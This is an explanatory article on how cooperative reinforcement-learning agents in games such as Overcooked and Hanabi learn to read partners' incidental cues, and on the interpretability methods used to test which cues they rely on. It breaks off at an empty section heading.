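# How Learned Agents Read a Partner's Intentions from Incidental Cues

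## What does it mean to read a partner's intention from an incidental cue?

Two cooks share a kitchen and earn the same points for every soup that either of them serves. One pot holds a finished soup, and a second pot still needs one more onion. The first cook turns towards the dish rack. The second cook sees the turn, infers that the first cook will serve the soup, and goes for an onion. The first cook turned because a cook has to face the rack to take a dish, not to send a signal, but the turn still revealed the plan.

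An incidental cue is an observable feature of a partner's behaviour that predicts what the partner will do or what it knows, even though the partner did not produce it to inform anyone. The direction a partner faces, its position, its timing and what it leaves undone can all be incidental cues. Researchers who train artificial agents to cooperate want to know which of these cues the agents learn to use, and whether the cues still work with an unfamiliar partner.

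Biologists draw a similar line between cues and signals. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a wolf can tell from an injured deer's limp that the deer will be easy prey. The limp is a cue because it informs the wolf without benefiting the deer. A signal exists because of its effect on whoever receives it. Cartmill contrasts an injured pigeon's limp, which is a by-product of the injury, with the broken-wing display that natural selection shaped in some birds to lure predators away.

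An agent can also misread a cue. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a kitchen in which a human player stands close to a dish dispenser and a cooked soup, while an artificial agent faces a pot that is not yet full. Given this layout, the best joint plan is for the human to add the missing onion and the agent to serve the soup. But the human's position suggests that they are about to pick up a dish. An agent that assumes its partner will play optimally will expect the human to turn round for the onion, and will carry on towards its own dish dispenser. Both players then go for a dish, and neither adds the onion.

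### Tasks, policies and partners

The usual formal description of such a task is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The world is in some state, and each agent receives an observation that may show only part of it. Each agent then picks an action on the basis of everything it has observed and done so far. The actions jointly influence the next state, and the whole team receives a single shared reward. An agent's policy is the rule that turns its history into a choice of action. In the notation of Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, the value of a pair of policies is

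$$J(\pi^1,\pi^2)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad a^i_t \sim \pi^i(a \mid \tau^i_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight, $a^i_t$ is the action of agent $i$, and $\tau^i_t$ is that agent's history.

Reinforcement learning searches for policies with a high $J$ by trial and error. The agents act, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Since the partner's visible behaviour is part of the history, a policy can come to depend on any feature of that behaviour that helps it earn reward. The formula has no term for why a feature helps, so as long as training continues with the same partner, a quirk of that partner counts as much as a pattern that holds for every competent partner.

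This matters because agents usually train in self-play, which means an agent is trained or tested with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, with no further training. Scores can be much lower in cross-play. At the card game Hanabi, one type of agent that Hu and colleagues tested averaged about 24 of 25 points in self-play and 2.5 in cross-play.

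A toy game from the same paper shows how that can happen. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers, and they earn a point if they choose the same one. If they can't agree beforehand, their expected reward is 0.1. Suppose one lever is now worth 0.9 points and the other nine are still worth 1. Agents in self-play settle on one of the nine, since that gives the highest reward with their current partner, but another pair of agents will probably have settled on a different one. Two strangers who guess among the nine can expect about 0.11 points. They can earn 0.9 by both choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out from the description of the game.

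Finding a training method that leads agents to the 0.9 lever is a small example of zero-shot coordination. Hu and colleagues describe zero-shot coordination as a problem for designers, such as several firms whose self-driving cars will meet on the road. The designers may agree on a training method, but not on the strategies it produces. Their agents then meet once, with fixed policies and no record of each other's behaviour. However, each agent's partner has also been prepared for such a meeting by another designer.

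Ad hoc teamwork drops that last assumption. The problem is to build a single agent that cooperates with unfamiliar teammates whose design it does not control, and the agent can typically learn about them during play. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) even proposes showing the agent ten games that its future teammates have played among themselves. Usage varies, though, and *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) treats zero-shot coordination as ad hoc teamwork without adaptation during play. An agent that can learn from watching its partner may work out what that partner's habits mean, while an agent with a fixed policy can use only the interpretations it already has.

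### Overcooked and Hanabi

Most of the evidence comes from two games. Carroll and colleagues built the first, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks move on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or "interact". The effect of "interact" depends on the square the player faces, so a cook must face a dispenser, pot or counter to use it. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) keeps this rule in a version with tomato soup. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a version in which two players who try to enter the same square both fail to move.

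Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, each with its own coordination problem. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others. In Coordination Ring, the cooks must travel around a loop between opposite corners. Forced Coordination separates them so that neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter works better than the more obvious plan of carrying them around it. These layouts are still in use, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports its results by layout.

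*Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022) notes that Overcooked has no partial observability. A cook can see everything in the standard kitchen but can't see the partner's plan.

In Hanabi the players lack facts as well as plans. Bard and colleagues set out the rules. Two to five players hold four or five cards each, and each player sees every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Every colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point per card for a maximum of 25. On each turn a player does one of the following:

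- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in another player's hand. At least one card must match. A hint costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- **Discard.** The player throws a card away face up, draws a new one and recovers a token. This is possible only when the team has fewer than eight tokens.
- **Play.** The player tries to add a card to a stack. If the card is the next one in its colour, it stays there. If not, the team discards it and loses one of three life tokens.

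The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, loses its third life, or runs out the deck and everyone takes a last turn. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero, though many researchers count the cards it had played. Hints are scarce by design. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 in a game, too few to fully identify all 25 cards it needs to play. Good teams therefore have to infer more from each other's actions than the hints literally contain.

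### Where a cue gets its meaning

Literal information is what the rules of the task guarantee, whatever the partner's habits. Researchers call a policy grounded if it uses only this information. In Overcooked, for example, soup can be ready 20 timesteps after the third onion goes into a pot, no matter who put the onion there or why. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) defines literal information in Hanabi as the positive content of each hint (these cards are red), the negative content (the others are not) and a count of the cards in view. The definition excludes any inference about why the partner chose that hint.

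In one of their examples, hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to a rank between 2 and 5, and the other cards in the hand carry no hints. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card will fit only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. After subtracting the cards already in view, it could be any of eight physical cards, of which one is a red 2 and two are blue 4s. The card would therefore fail with probability 5/8, so playing it is a poor bet on literal information alone.

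Other links between behaviour and intention hold because a competent partner has little choice in how to do the task. The cook's turn towards the dish rack is one of these task-driven cues. Anyone who wants a dish must face the rack, whether they learned the game from people, from a copy of themselves or from a textbook. But a cook who faces the rack may just be passing by. A task-driven cue can therefore be reliable across partners and still mislead on a given occasion.

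Hanabi has regularities of this kind too. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners start pointing out playable cards in their first game, and that beginners who receive such a hint will play a card they have only partly identified. The beginners reason that a partner with few hints is unlikely to waste one. Players need no prior agreement to infer this, even though it goes beyond the hint's literal information. Fukushima and colleagues therefore warn against treating all meaning beyond the literal as convention, since a partner who prefers to hint playable cards also gives the hint extra meaning.

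A convention is a regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect, and that the partners could equally well have settled another way. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 account is arguably still the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates it with two people who want to meet for dinner and do not mind which of two restaurants they go to, as long as both choose the same one. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would work as well if everyone did it. Eating and sleeping are not conventions, even though everybody does them.

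Lewis's demanding definition of convention requires that everyone conform to a regularity in behavior and expect the others to conform. Everyone must also have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and must prefer that all conform if all but one do. If people followed some incompatible alternative instead, everyone would have the same preference about conforming to that. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

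A trained neural network probably does not meet the conditions about expectation and knowledge, but an amendment by the philosopher Tyler Burge makes the concept of convention easier to apply. Burge imagines an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional, because it arose by historical accident and they could have learned another that served the same purpose. On this view, nobody has to be aware of the alternative. Similarly, a different training run could have given trained agents a different code that worked just as well. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) accordingly uses the term for both people and artificial agents. Bard and colleagues are more cautious and describe a learned policy's conventions as a convenient abstraction, since the agents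 do not encode them explicitly.

Hanabi agents provide clear examples. Carroll and colleagues mention trained agents that hinted "red" or "yellow" to indicate that the partner's newest card was playable. Nothing in the rules connects those colours with the newest card, and the five colours are interchangeable, so "blue" and "green" would have worked equally well. Hu and colleagues describe a pairing in which one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second".

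### One cue, different classes

The same visible behaviour can fall into different classes, depending on what the task allows. Facing the dish rack has a task-driven meaning in Overcooked because cooks can interact only with the square ahead. If they could interact with any neighbouring square, the task would not constrain which way they faced, and a pair could use direction for anything, including a code that no outsider would guess.

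The five kitchens contain a case of this sort. In Forced Coordination, an onion on the shared counter is there for the partner, because the cook who put it down cannot finish a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, a cook can also carry the onion around to the pot, so a partner will read an onion on the counter as an offer only if they have adopted the passing plan. Passing is faster, so competent pairs have a reason to converge on it. Their choice of where on the counter to pass may be more arbitrary.

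The boundary is therefore a matter of degree, as several philosophers have argued about convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports proposals to measure how arbitrary a solution is by how likely it was to emerge, which would make almost every solution at least slightly conventional. For agents, this suggests asking how many competent partners, trained elsewhere, would show the same link between the behaviour and the intention. Researchers can disagree about particular cases. Grupen's dissertation *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) took cooking agents' dependence on a teammate's orientation as a sign of highly specialised conventions, but wherever cooks must face what they use, any partner's orientation should indicate something about its intention.

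### What is incidental about a hint

In Hanabi, the circumstances around a hint can be an incidental cue, but its content is not, because a hint is a deliberate message. Bard and colleagues explain the distinction in terms of what happens and why, since an action changes the game and a player's choice of it gives further information.

Timing is one such circumstance. If a partner hints at a card just after the red stack has grown, it is probably because the card has only now become playable. The choice of which card to touch is another. Bard and colleagues describe a player who holds a red 1, which is playable, and a yellow 1, which is not. A teammate could name the rank, which would point to both cards, but says "red" instead. Literally, the player learns only that one card is red. But the teammate had little reason to mention that card unless it could be played, and choosing colour over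 rank suggests that the player also holds a 1 that cannot be played.

A player can also learn from a partner's silence. Players usually give priority to warning a teammate who is about to discard the last copy of a needed card, so a player who receives no warning can infer that the card they are about to discard is probably safe. This works only if the partner would have given the warning, and the player has to know which situations call for one. People who play face to face can also use a partner's eye movements and the time the partner takes to decide.

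Skilled players may choose the timing or the card because they expect a teammate to draw the inference, which makes the choice a signal. Joint training can also turn a cue into a signal without any such expectation. Suppose that a cook first turns to the dish rack early by chance, and that the partner's quicker response earns both of them more reward. Training will then favour the early turn partly because of its effect on the partner. By the biologists' definition, which can be extended to learned behaviour, the turn is changing from a cue into a signal, though it may look the same to an observer.

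## How can researchers tell which cue an agent relies on?

Researchers can rarely tell which cue an agent is using by watching it play well with a partner, because the cues tend to occur together in ordinary play. Suppose an agent and its partner share a room with one target on the left and one on the right, and they score only if they cover both. In 100 training episodes, the partner goes left 50 times and right 50 times, always starting on the side of the target it will go to and always facing that target. The agent learns to take the other target. It may be responding to the partner's starting side, to the direction the partner faces or to both, and the 100 episodes would look the same in each case.

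This problem also occurs in image classifiers. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes models that should tell waterbirds from landbirds but learn to rely on the background, since most of the waterbirds photographed are on water. The survey calls such a correlation spurious only relative to the features the designers want the model to use. The same applies to an agent's cues. If partners have to face whatever they walk towards, facing direction will still work as a cue with a new partner, while the starting side may work only with the current one.

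### Decoding with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on an agent's internal activity to test whether they can decode some fact from it. They record the activity over many episodes, train the classifier on some of them and score it on the rest. In the example, a probe could decode both the starting side and the facing direction perfectly. The two match in every episode, so a probe for the starting side would succeed by picking up the facing direction even if the network had discarded the starting side.

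Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, studied a game in which three agents had to cover three landmarks. They could predict a teammate's final landmark from the activity in the first hidden layer of one agent's network with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. Predictions from the agent's raw observations were less accurate, even though the network computes this activity from those observations alone, so the network had made the information easier to read out.

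A high probe score can also have a simpler explanation. Under the standard training method, one of these agents took the same landmark in 99% of the successful episodes, so a probe could predict its destination without using any information from the activity. Matiisen and colleagues avoided this by probing agents trained with their order shuffled in every episode, which prevented fixed preferences. In other cases, the probe mostly recovers information that was already in the agent's input. *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) reports that a probe could identify the unit type of cooperating *StarCraft* agents with about 74% accuracy, again with chance at 33%. Accuracy was 49% for agents trained without their own unit type in the input.

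In Overcooked, the network controlling a cook receives the partner's orientation as input, so decoding that orientation from the network reveals little. Decoding the partner's next destination would be more interesting, but it would show only that the information is present, and the agent's choice might not depend on it.

### Mutual information and unread messages

Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a cue $C$ in the agent's observations and the agent's action $A$, it is

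$$I(C;A)=\sum_{c,a}p(c,a)\log_2\frac{p(c,a)}{p(c)\,p(a)}$$

where $p(c,a)$ is how often the cue value and the action occur together. The result is zero if the two are independent. In the example, each cue has two equally common values and each value always goes with one action, so the sum is $2\times\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4}=1$ bit. This holds for the starting side and for the facing direction, so the measure cannot separate them.

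Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling from positive listening, which such statistics can conflate. An agent shows positive signalling when its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening when a message it receives changes what it does. Their experiments show that signalling can emerge even when no agent listens.

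Lowe and colleagues had two agents play a game with a new random payoff table in every round. Both agents saw the table, exchanged free messages and then acted at the same time. The messages predicted the sender's action, with a mutual information of 0.20 in the smallest games. But when the researchers changed a message, the recipient's action probabilities barely changed in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The researchers then trained new agents whose messages were replaced with random ones before delivery, so the messages couldn't help either agent. The mutual information between an agent's original message and its own action was still 0.20.

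This happened because the same hidden layers produced both the action and the message, so features that the network had learned for choosing actions also affected the messages. With separate networks, the figure fell to 0.03. The recipients also had little reason to read the messages. The payoff table already indicated what the sender would do, so a classifier could predict the sender's action about as well without the message as with it. An agent may likewise ignore its partner's facing direction if the partner's position and the state of the pots already reveal where the partner is going.

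### Measuring influence

Instantaneous coordination applies the same formula to two agents. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) compute $I(a^k_t;a^j_{t+1})$, the mutual information between agent $k$'s action and agent $j$'s next action, and a version for messages. A high value does not prove influence, since both agents may be reacting to the same event, such as a soup that has just finished cooking.

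An instantaneous coordination of zero does not rule out influence either. Lowe and colleagues imagine an agent that always announces its action truthfully and a teammate that always picks the best response. The best response depends on the payoff table, which is random, so over many games the teammate chooses each action equally often after each message. Instantaneous coordination is therefore zero in expectation, even though the teammate uses every message.

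The remedy is to hold the situation fixed and ask what the teammate would have done if the first agent had acted differently. For a single teammate, Jaques and colleagues define the influence of $k$'s action as

$$c^k_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,p(a^j_t\mid a^k_t,s^j_t)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a}p(a^j_t\mid\tilde a,s^j_t)\,p(\tilde a\mid s^j_t)\Big]$$

Here $s^j_t$ is what the teammate sees and $\tilde a$ runs over the actions that $k$ could have taken. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the teammate's action probabilities are from their average over those alternatives. The calculation requires access to the teammate's policy or a good model of it, and must also account for the teammate's memory.

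Jaques and colleagues used this quantity as an extra reward. In one game, an agent trained with it moved only when it was going for an apple. When it set off, a teammate could infer that there was an apple outside the teammate's field of view, and the teammate's action probabilities shifted. The movement might have begun as a by-product of foraging, but the reward for influence made it more like a signal. In a related experiment with messages, an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of timesteps, so an average over a whole game can hide the few moments when influence is high.

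Newer measures are designed to capture more of an action's influence, but they treat the action as a whole. *MAGIC* (2026) compares a teammate's possible futures over several steps, because giving way now may help only later. It also separates useful influence from strong influence that hurts the team. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how an action changes teammates' certainty about their own decisions, without needing access to the reward. However, a cook that turns towards the dish rack may change its orientation, position and timing together, and measuring the turn's influence does not reveal which of these the teammate responded to.

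### Changing one cue at a time

To tell which cue an agent relies on, a researcher has to break the correlation between the cues. In the invented example, suppose the researcher sets the partner's starting side and facing direction independently and runs 20 test episodes for each combination. The correct response to a partner heading left is to take the right-hand target.

| Partner starts | Partner faces | Agent takes the right-hand target |
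|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 20 of 20 |
| Left | Right | 2 of 20 |
| Right | Left | 19 of 20 |
| Right | Right | 0 of 20 |

When the partner starts on the left, turning it around changes the agent's choice in 18 of 20 episodes. Moving the partner's starting position while it still faces left changes the choice in only one, so this agent relies on the direction the partner faces.

Testing all four combinations of cue directions can reveal effects that changing one cue at a time would miss. For example, an agent might take the right-hand target if either cue points left. A researcher who started with both cues pointing left and changed one at a time would see no effect, and might wrongly conclude that neither cue mattered.

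Attribution methods take less work and can serve as a first check. SHAP, for example, assigns each input a share of the network's output. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP to simulated prey that had learned to herd, and found that the position of the nearest predator had the largest effect on how the prey turned. They then retrained the prey with some inputs masked. The prey still aligned and grouped without their neighbours' orientation, but their coordination disappeared without relative positions.

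Mi and colleagues take this as causal confirmation that position matters and orientation does not. But retraining shows what agents need in order to learn the behaviour, and the original prey may still have used orientation. Retrained agents can also find a substitute cue. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* found that cooking agents retrained without orientation came to depend on whether their teammate had soup.

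Some networks contain attention weights, which determine how much each teammate's features contribute to a calculation. Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, warns against reading these weights as explanations and checks them by occlusion, which means blanking out one teammate's data and measuring the change in the policy. In small teams, the two measures had a correlation of 0.66 before normalisation and 0.98 after it. Hong's results also changed with the number of training runs. With three runs, the attacking agents seemed to attend mostly to the frontline teammate, but with five, they attended mostly to the support teammate in four of the runs. Separate runs can produce agents with different habits, so a finding about one trained agent may not hold for the next.

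### Changing an internal estimate

Researchers can also intervene inside the network. One way is to build it with a concept bottleneck, a layer that must estimate named facts before the network chooses an action. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) uses this design in a robot game of tag, where the facts include the opposing team's strategy. A researcher can overwrite one estimate and see whether the action changes. Some of the paper's networks also have a side channel that carries other information past the bottleneck, and a fact that leaks into it can still affect the action after the overwrite. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ge, Zhu and Chen, 2025) puts the concepts in the network that combines the agents' value estimates during training. Overwriting a concept there changes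 the estimated value for the team but doesn't directly change what an agent does.

Activation patching works on networks without a bottleneck. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a partner facing left (the "clean" input) and a partner facing right (the "corrupted" one), and saves the internal activity from both. The researcher then runs the corrupted input again, with the activity at one layer replaced by the clean version. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) measures the effect of a layer by comparing this patched run with the ordinary corrupted run:

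$$E_\ell = m_{\text{patched at }\ell} - m_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Here $m$ is a number computed from the network's output, such as the probability that the agent takes the right-hand target. A large difference suggests that this layer carries information about facing direction that affects the choice.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for using such methods on trained agents because the methods require no change to the architecture. Their paper mostly proposes applications, and they describe interpretability work on multi-agent learning as "anecdotal". In a more recent example, *Not Just RLHF* (2026) patched a language model at ten layers while other agents pressed it towards wrong answers. Wherever the pressure had changed the model's answers, the effect of patching rose between layers 14 and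 18, regardless of how many agents were wrong.

Patching one site at a time can miss interactions between sites, just as changing one cue at a time can miss interactions between cues. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) tested for interactions between pairs of sites in three language models. In 171 of 185 runs, the predicted interaction was over ten times more visible when both sites were patched together.

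### Two traps

An intervention can create a situation that the agent never encountered in training. In the example, no training partner ever started on the left and faced right, so the middle rows of the table show how the network handles an unfamiliar combination. Cruder changes are riskier. Lowe and colleagues point out that setting all messages to zero at test time can make a network fail even if the messages contained nothing useful. They recommend substituting other possible messages or training a comparison group without the channel.

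Patching can also push internal activity outside its natural range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with natural states that fill a disc of radius $r$. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from the state $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$, the patched state is $(r,r)$, which lies outside the disc, $r\sqrt2$ from its centre. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate pathways that the network never uses naturally.

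Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. Some interventions then produced the expected answer through a planted pathway. Measuring the distance from the patched state to its nearest natural neighbour did not reliably detect these cases, and on one task it did worse than chance in every model. The problem may be rare in practice, since at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models showed signs of it, but the test behind that figure can miss pathways that stay within each unit's normal range. Natural episodes in which the cues happen to diverge are safer to use, if any exist.

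The other problem is that blocking any frequent action lowers the score, whatever the action meant. Suppose a Hanabi agent hints a colour on 30% of its turns, and its team scores five points less when a researcher forbids colour hints. The hints may have carried a private code, but the team has also lost a way to pass on literal information, and the agent must take its second choice on almost a third of its turns. A fair comparison blocks other actions equally often, as studies with matched random masks do. In Overcooked, a cook who is not allowed to face the dish rack can't pick up a dish, so the score would collapse even if the partner never observed which way the cook was facing. To test the cue, the researcher should let the cook turn and change only what the partner observes.

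### Literal baselines and new partners

In Hanabi, researchers can calculate exactly how likely a play is to fail given only the literal information. For the partly identified card described earlier, the probability is 5/8. If an agent plays many cards with similar odds and far fewer than 5/8 of them fail, it must be using additional information. Fukushima and colleagues turn the difference between the expected and actual failure rates into a score, the convention gap. The comparison does not identify the cue, and the additional information may come from a task-driven regularity as easily as from a convention. Overcooked has no equally exact baseline, because its rules do not assign a probability to the partner's next move.

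Researchers can also keep the agent and replace its partners. Matiisen and colleagues paired one trained agent with two simple agents that always went to fixed landmarks, which left one landmark free. The agent that had almost always taken the third landmark in training covered the free landmark in 78% of episodes when it was the third, but in only 5% or 2% when it was one of the others. The agent was mostly following its own habit and paying little attention to where its teammates went.

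A fall in the score is usually harder to interpret, because the new partner may be less skilled or may lead the agent into unfamiliar situations. The swap is more informative if the new partner differs in only one known habit. In the invented example, the new partner could start on either side at random but still face its target.

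## Which cues do agents use when they move in a shared space?

An agent that shares a space with a partner can observe where the partner is, which way it faces and when it moves. Which of these cues the agent learns to use depends on the task. In a cooking game, agents relied on which way their partner faced. In a pursuit game, agents caught a much faster target only if they could see their teammates. Researchers ran most of these experiments between 2018 and 2023, on small neural networks that learned each game from scratch.

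### A policy with readable estimates

The cooking result depends on the concept bottleneck, which lets researchers overwrite an agent's estimate of what its partner is doing. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues developed the design for classifiers in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). For example, a network that grades arthritis from a knee scan first estimates features such as joint spacing and bone spurs, then grades the scan from those estimates alone. If an estimate is wrong, a person can correct it and get a more accurate grade.

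In 2022 Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, adapted the design to agents that learn together, and Grupen's dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, gives the fuller account. At each timestep an agent receives its own position and orientation, along with an image of the 5×5 squares around it. The first part of its network, $f$, turns this observation $o$ into a list of estimates $\hat c$. The second part chooses an action $a$ from the estimates and nothing else:

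$$\hat c = f(o), \qquad a \sim \pi^{\text{act}}(a \mid \hat c)$$

In the cooking game, the estimates cover each cook's position and orientation and whether it is carrying a tomato, a dish or soup. They also cover the pot's position, contents and progress, and the location of every tomato and dish. The simulator supplies the true values during training, which minimises

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_C$$

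Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $L_C$ is the total error of the estimates, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that error. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, these agents earned about as much reward as ordinary ones. At 5 or above, they stopped learning the task in all but the simplest kitchen, because training improved the estimates at the expense of the actions.

To test a cue, a researcher replaces one estimate $\hat c_j$ with another value $\bar c_j$, often zero, and measures how much reward the team loses:

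$$\Delta_j=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \hat c_j\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \bar c_j\Big]$$

The partner really does turn, walk and pick things up as before. Only the agent's estimate changes.

### Orientation in the kitchen

Grupen used cooking games from Melting Pot, DeepMind's suite of multi-agent environments. The recipe is the familiar one with tomatoes instead of onions, but a cook sees only nearby squares, so its partner may be out of view. Moving and turning are also separate actions, so a cook can walk one way while facing another.

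In one kitchen, each side has its own tomatoes, dishes and pot, so two cooks can either share the work or ignore each other. Grupen overwrote all of an agent's estimates about its teammate and ran 100 episodes with each of five random seeds. One pair had divided the work, with one cook carrying tomatoes from the bottom counter to the pot while the other stayed at the top and handled the dishes. The intervention made their reward collapse. In another pair, each cook made soup on its own side, and the intervention did not reduce their reward. Both pairs could make soup, so checking whether they completed the task would not have revealed this difference.

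How far reward fell also depended on the kitchen's layout. It fell to near zero for every policy Grupen trained when a counter split the kitchen and the cooks had to pass items across it. Reward fell substantially, but not to zero, in two layouts where passing was quicker but not necessary.

In the cooks that coordinated, Grupen then overwrote one estimate about the teammate at a time. Overwriting the teammate's orientation sharply reduced both cooks' reward, while overwriting its position or what it was carrying caused no such drop. This is good evidence that these cooks used the orientation estimate. The evidence that they ignored everything else is weaker, because two cues that can replace each other will each look unimportant when overwritten separately.

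An odd replacement value might simply have confused the network, so Grupen recorded which way each cook faced in ordinary play. The cook on tomato duty, for example, mostly faced south and east, towards the tomatoes and the pot. Its partner's network estimated the cook's orientation as four scores, one per compass direction. Grupen averaged the network's scores for the most common direction and used that as the replacement, so the second part of the network received a value it had often processed before. Grupen also rearranged the scores to indicate each of the other directions, including ones the cook rarely faced. The reward dropped in every case.

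Replacing the partner's estimated direction with the most common one also caused a drop, even though that direction is right more often than any other fixed direction. The agent therefore probably needs information about when its partner turns, not just which way it usually faces. However, a familiar direction can still form an unfamiliar combination with the other estimates, such as a partner who stands among the dishes but seems to face the tomatoes, and this may have contributed to the drop.

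The four scores might also carry useful information besides orientation, because both parts of the network train together. Overwriting the scores would remove that information too. Grupen tested for this in a different game by replacing every estimate with the simulator's true value. Reward fell only slightly, so the estimates there seem to have carried little extra information. In the basic kitchen, Grupen also trained a version in which reward could not alter the first part of the network, and it scored about as well as the original.

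The method can also identify a lazy agent, one that contributes nothing to the team's reward. Grupen tested this by overwriting a cook's estimates about itself. The reward dropped sharply in a team where both cooks worked, but did not change in a team where the disrupted cook never moved. It dropped a little in a third team, where a productive and an unproductive cook shared a workspace, perhaps because the disrupted cook got in the way. Laziness matters for the study of cues because an agent that works around an idle teammate has little reason to learn what a partner's behaviour means.

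### Is facing direction an arbitrary cue?

Grupen saw the dependence on one signal as a specialised convention and gave it as one reason trained agents often fail with new partners. But a cue need not be arbitrary just because an agent depends on it alone. The agent will fail if the cue disappears, but the cue may be one that every competent partner provides.

Cooks must face what they use, so the task partly determines what their facing direction means. Agents retrained without orientation came to use another cue, whether the teammate has soup. This cue is even less arbitrary, because a cook with soup has little to do except deliver it.

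Other parts of the link are less constrained. Since turning is a separate action, a cook can turn towards the pot several steps before reaching it or at the last moment, and a partner may get used to either habit. The cooks can also divide the labour in different ways. If only the cook fetching tomatoes ever faces south, its partner can learn that facing south means another tomato is coming, without considering what lies to the south.

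Suppose one agent has learned to link its partner's direction with the object in front of the partner, and another has learned to link "south" with tomatoes. With their original partners, the two agents would behave identically, and overwriting their estimate of the partner's direction would make both perform worse. If each then met a competent newcomer who prefers to leave and collect dishes at the southern counter, the first agent would respond correctly, while the second would expect a tomato.

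Researchers could separate these cases by pairing cooks from different training runs and repeating the intervention. Overwriting the cue should still lower the reward if the cue keeps its meaning, but should do little harm, and might even help, if the cue misleads the agent about its new partner. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* reports no such pairings for these cooks, so its explanation of failure with new partners remains a hypothesis.

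Other work on concept policies has had different aims. Zabounidis and colleagues developed a similar method in parallel and used interventions to correct agents' wrong estimates. More recently, Ge and colleagues used concepts to try to improve both coordination and interpretability.

### Orientation outside the kitchen

Orientation also mattered in Clean Up, a game where agents earn reward by collecting apples. The apples stop growing if nobody cleans the river, so the agents depend on each other even though each is rewarded for its own harvest. When Grupen overwrote agents' estimates, the rewards of Agent 1 and Agent 2 changed together, and the two spent more time idle and closer to each other. These changes alone would have suggested that they were coordinating.

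Grupen compared the effects of all the interventions, using a regression to identify, for each one, the few others whose effects best predicted its own. The regression showed no link between Agent 1's estimates about Agent 2 and Agent 2's estimates about Agent 1. Agent 1's estimates of the nearest pollution's position and Agent 4's orientation, however, were strongly linked.

Agent 4 regularly left the orchard to clean the river, and apples then appeared in the area it had left. On Grupen's account, Agent 1 used Agent 4's orientation and the state of the pollution to decide when to run for those apples. Without either estimate, Agent 1 collided with Agent 2, which is why their rewards changed together. The cue seems to depend more on habit here than in the kitchen. Somebody has to clean the river, but it need not be Agent 4. If an agent cleaned on a different schedule, the cue would predict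 the apples poorly.

Grupen studied agents during training in Capture the Flag and found that the orientations each agent relied on reflected its role. One agent on the red team, which was guarding its flag against a particular opponent, lost reward when Grupen overwrote its estimates of its own orientation and that opponent's, but not those of the other players. Its teammate, which ran between the two bases to capture flags, relied on every player's orientation.

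### Position in a pursuit game

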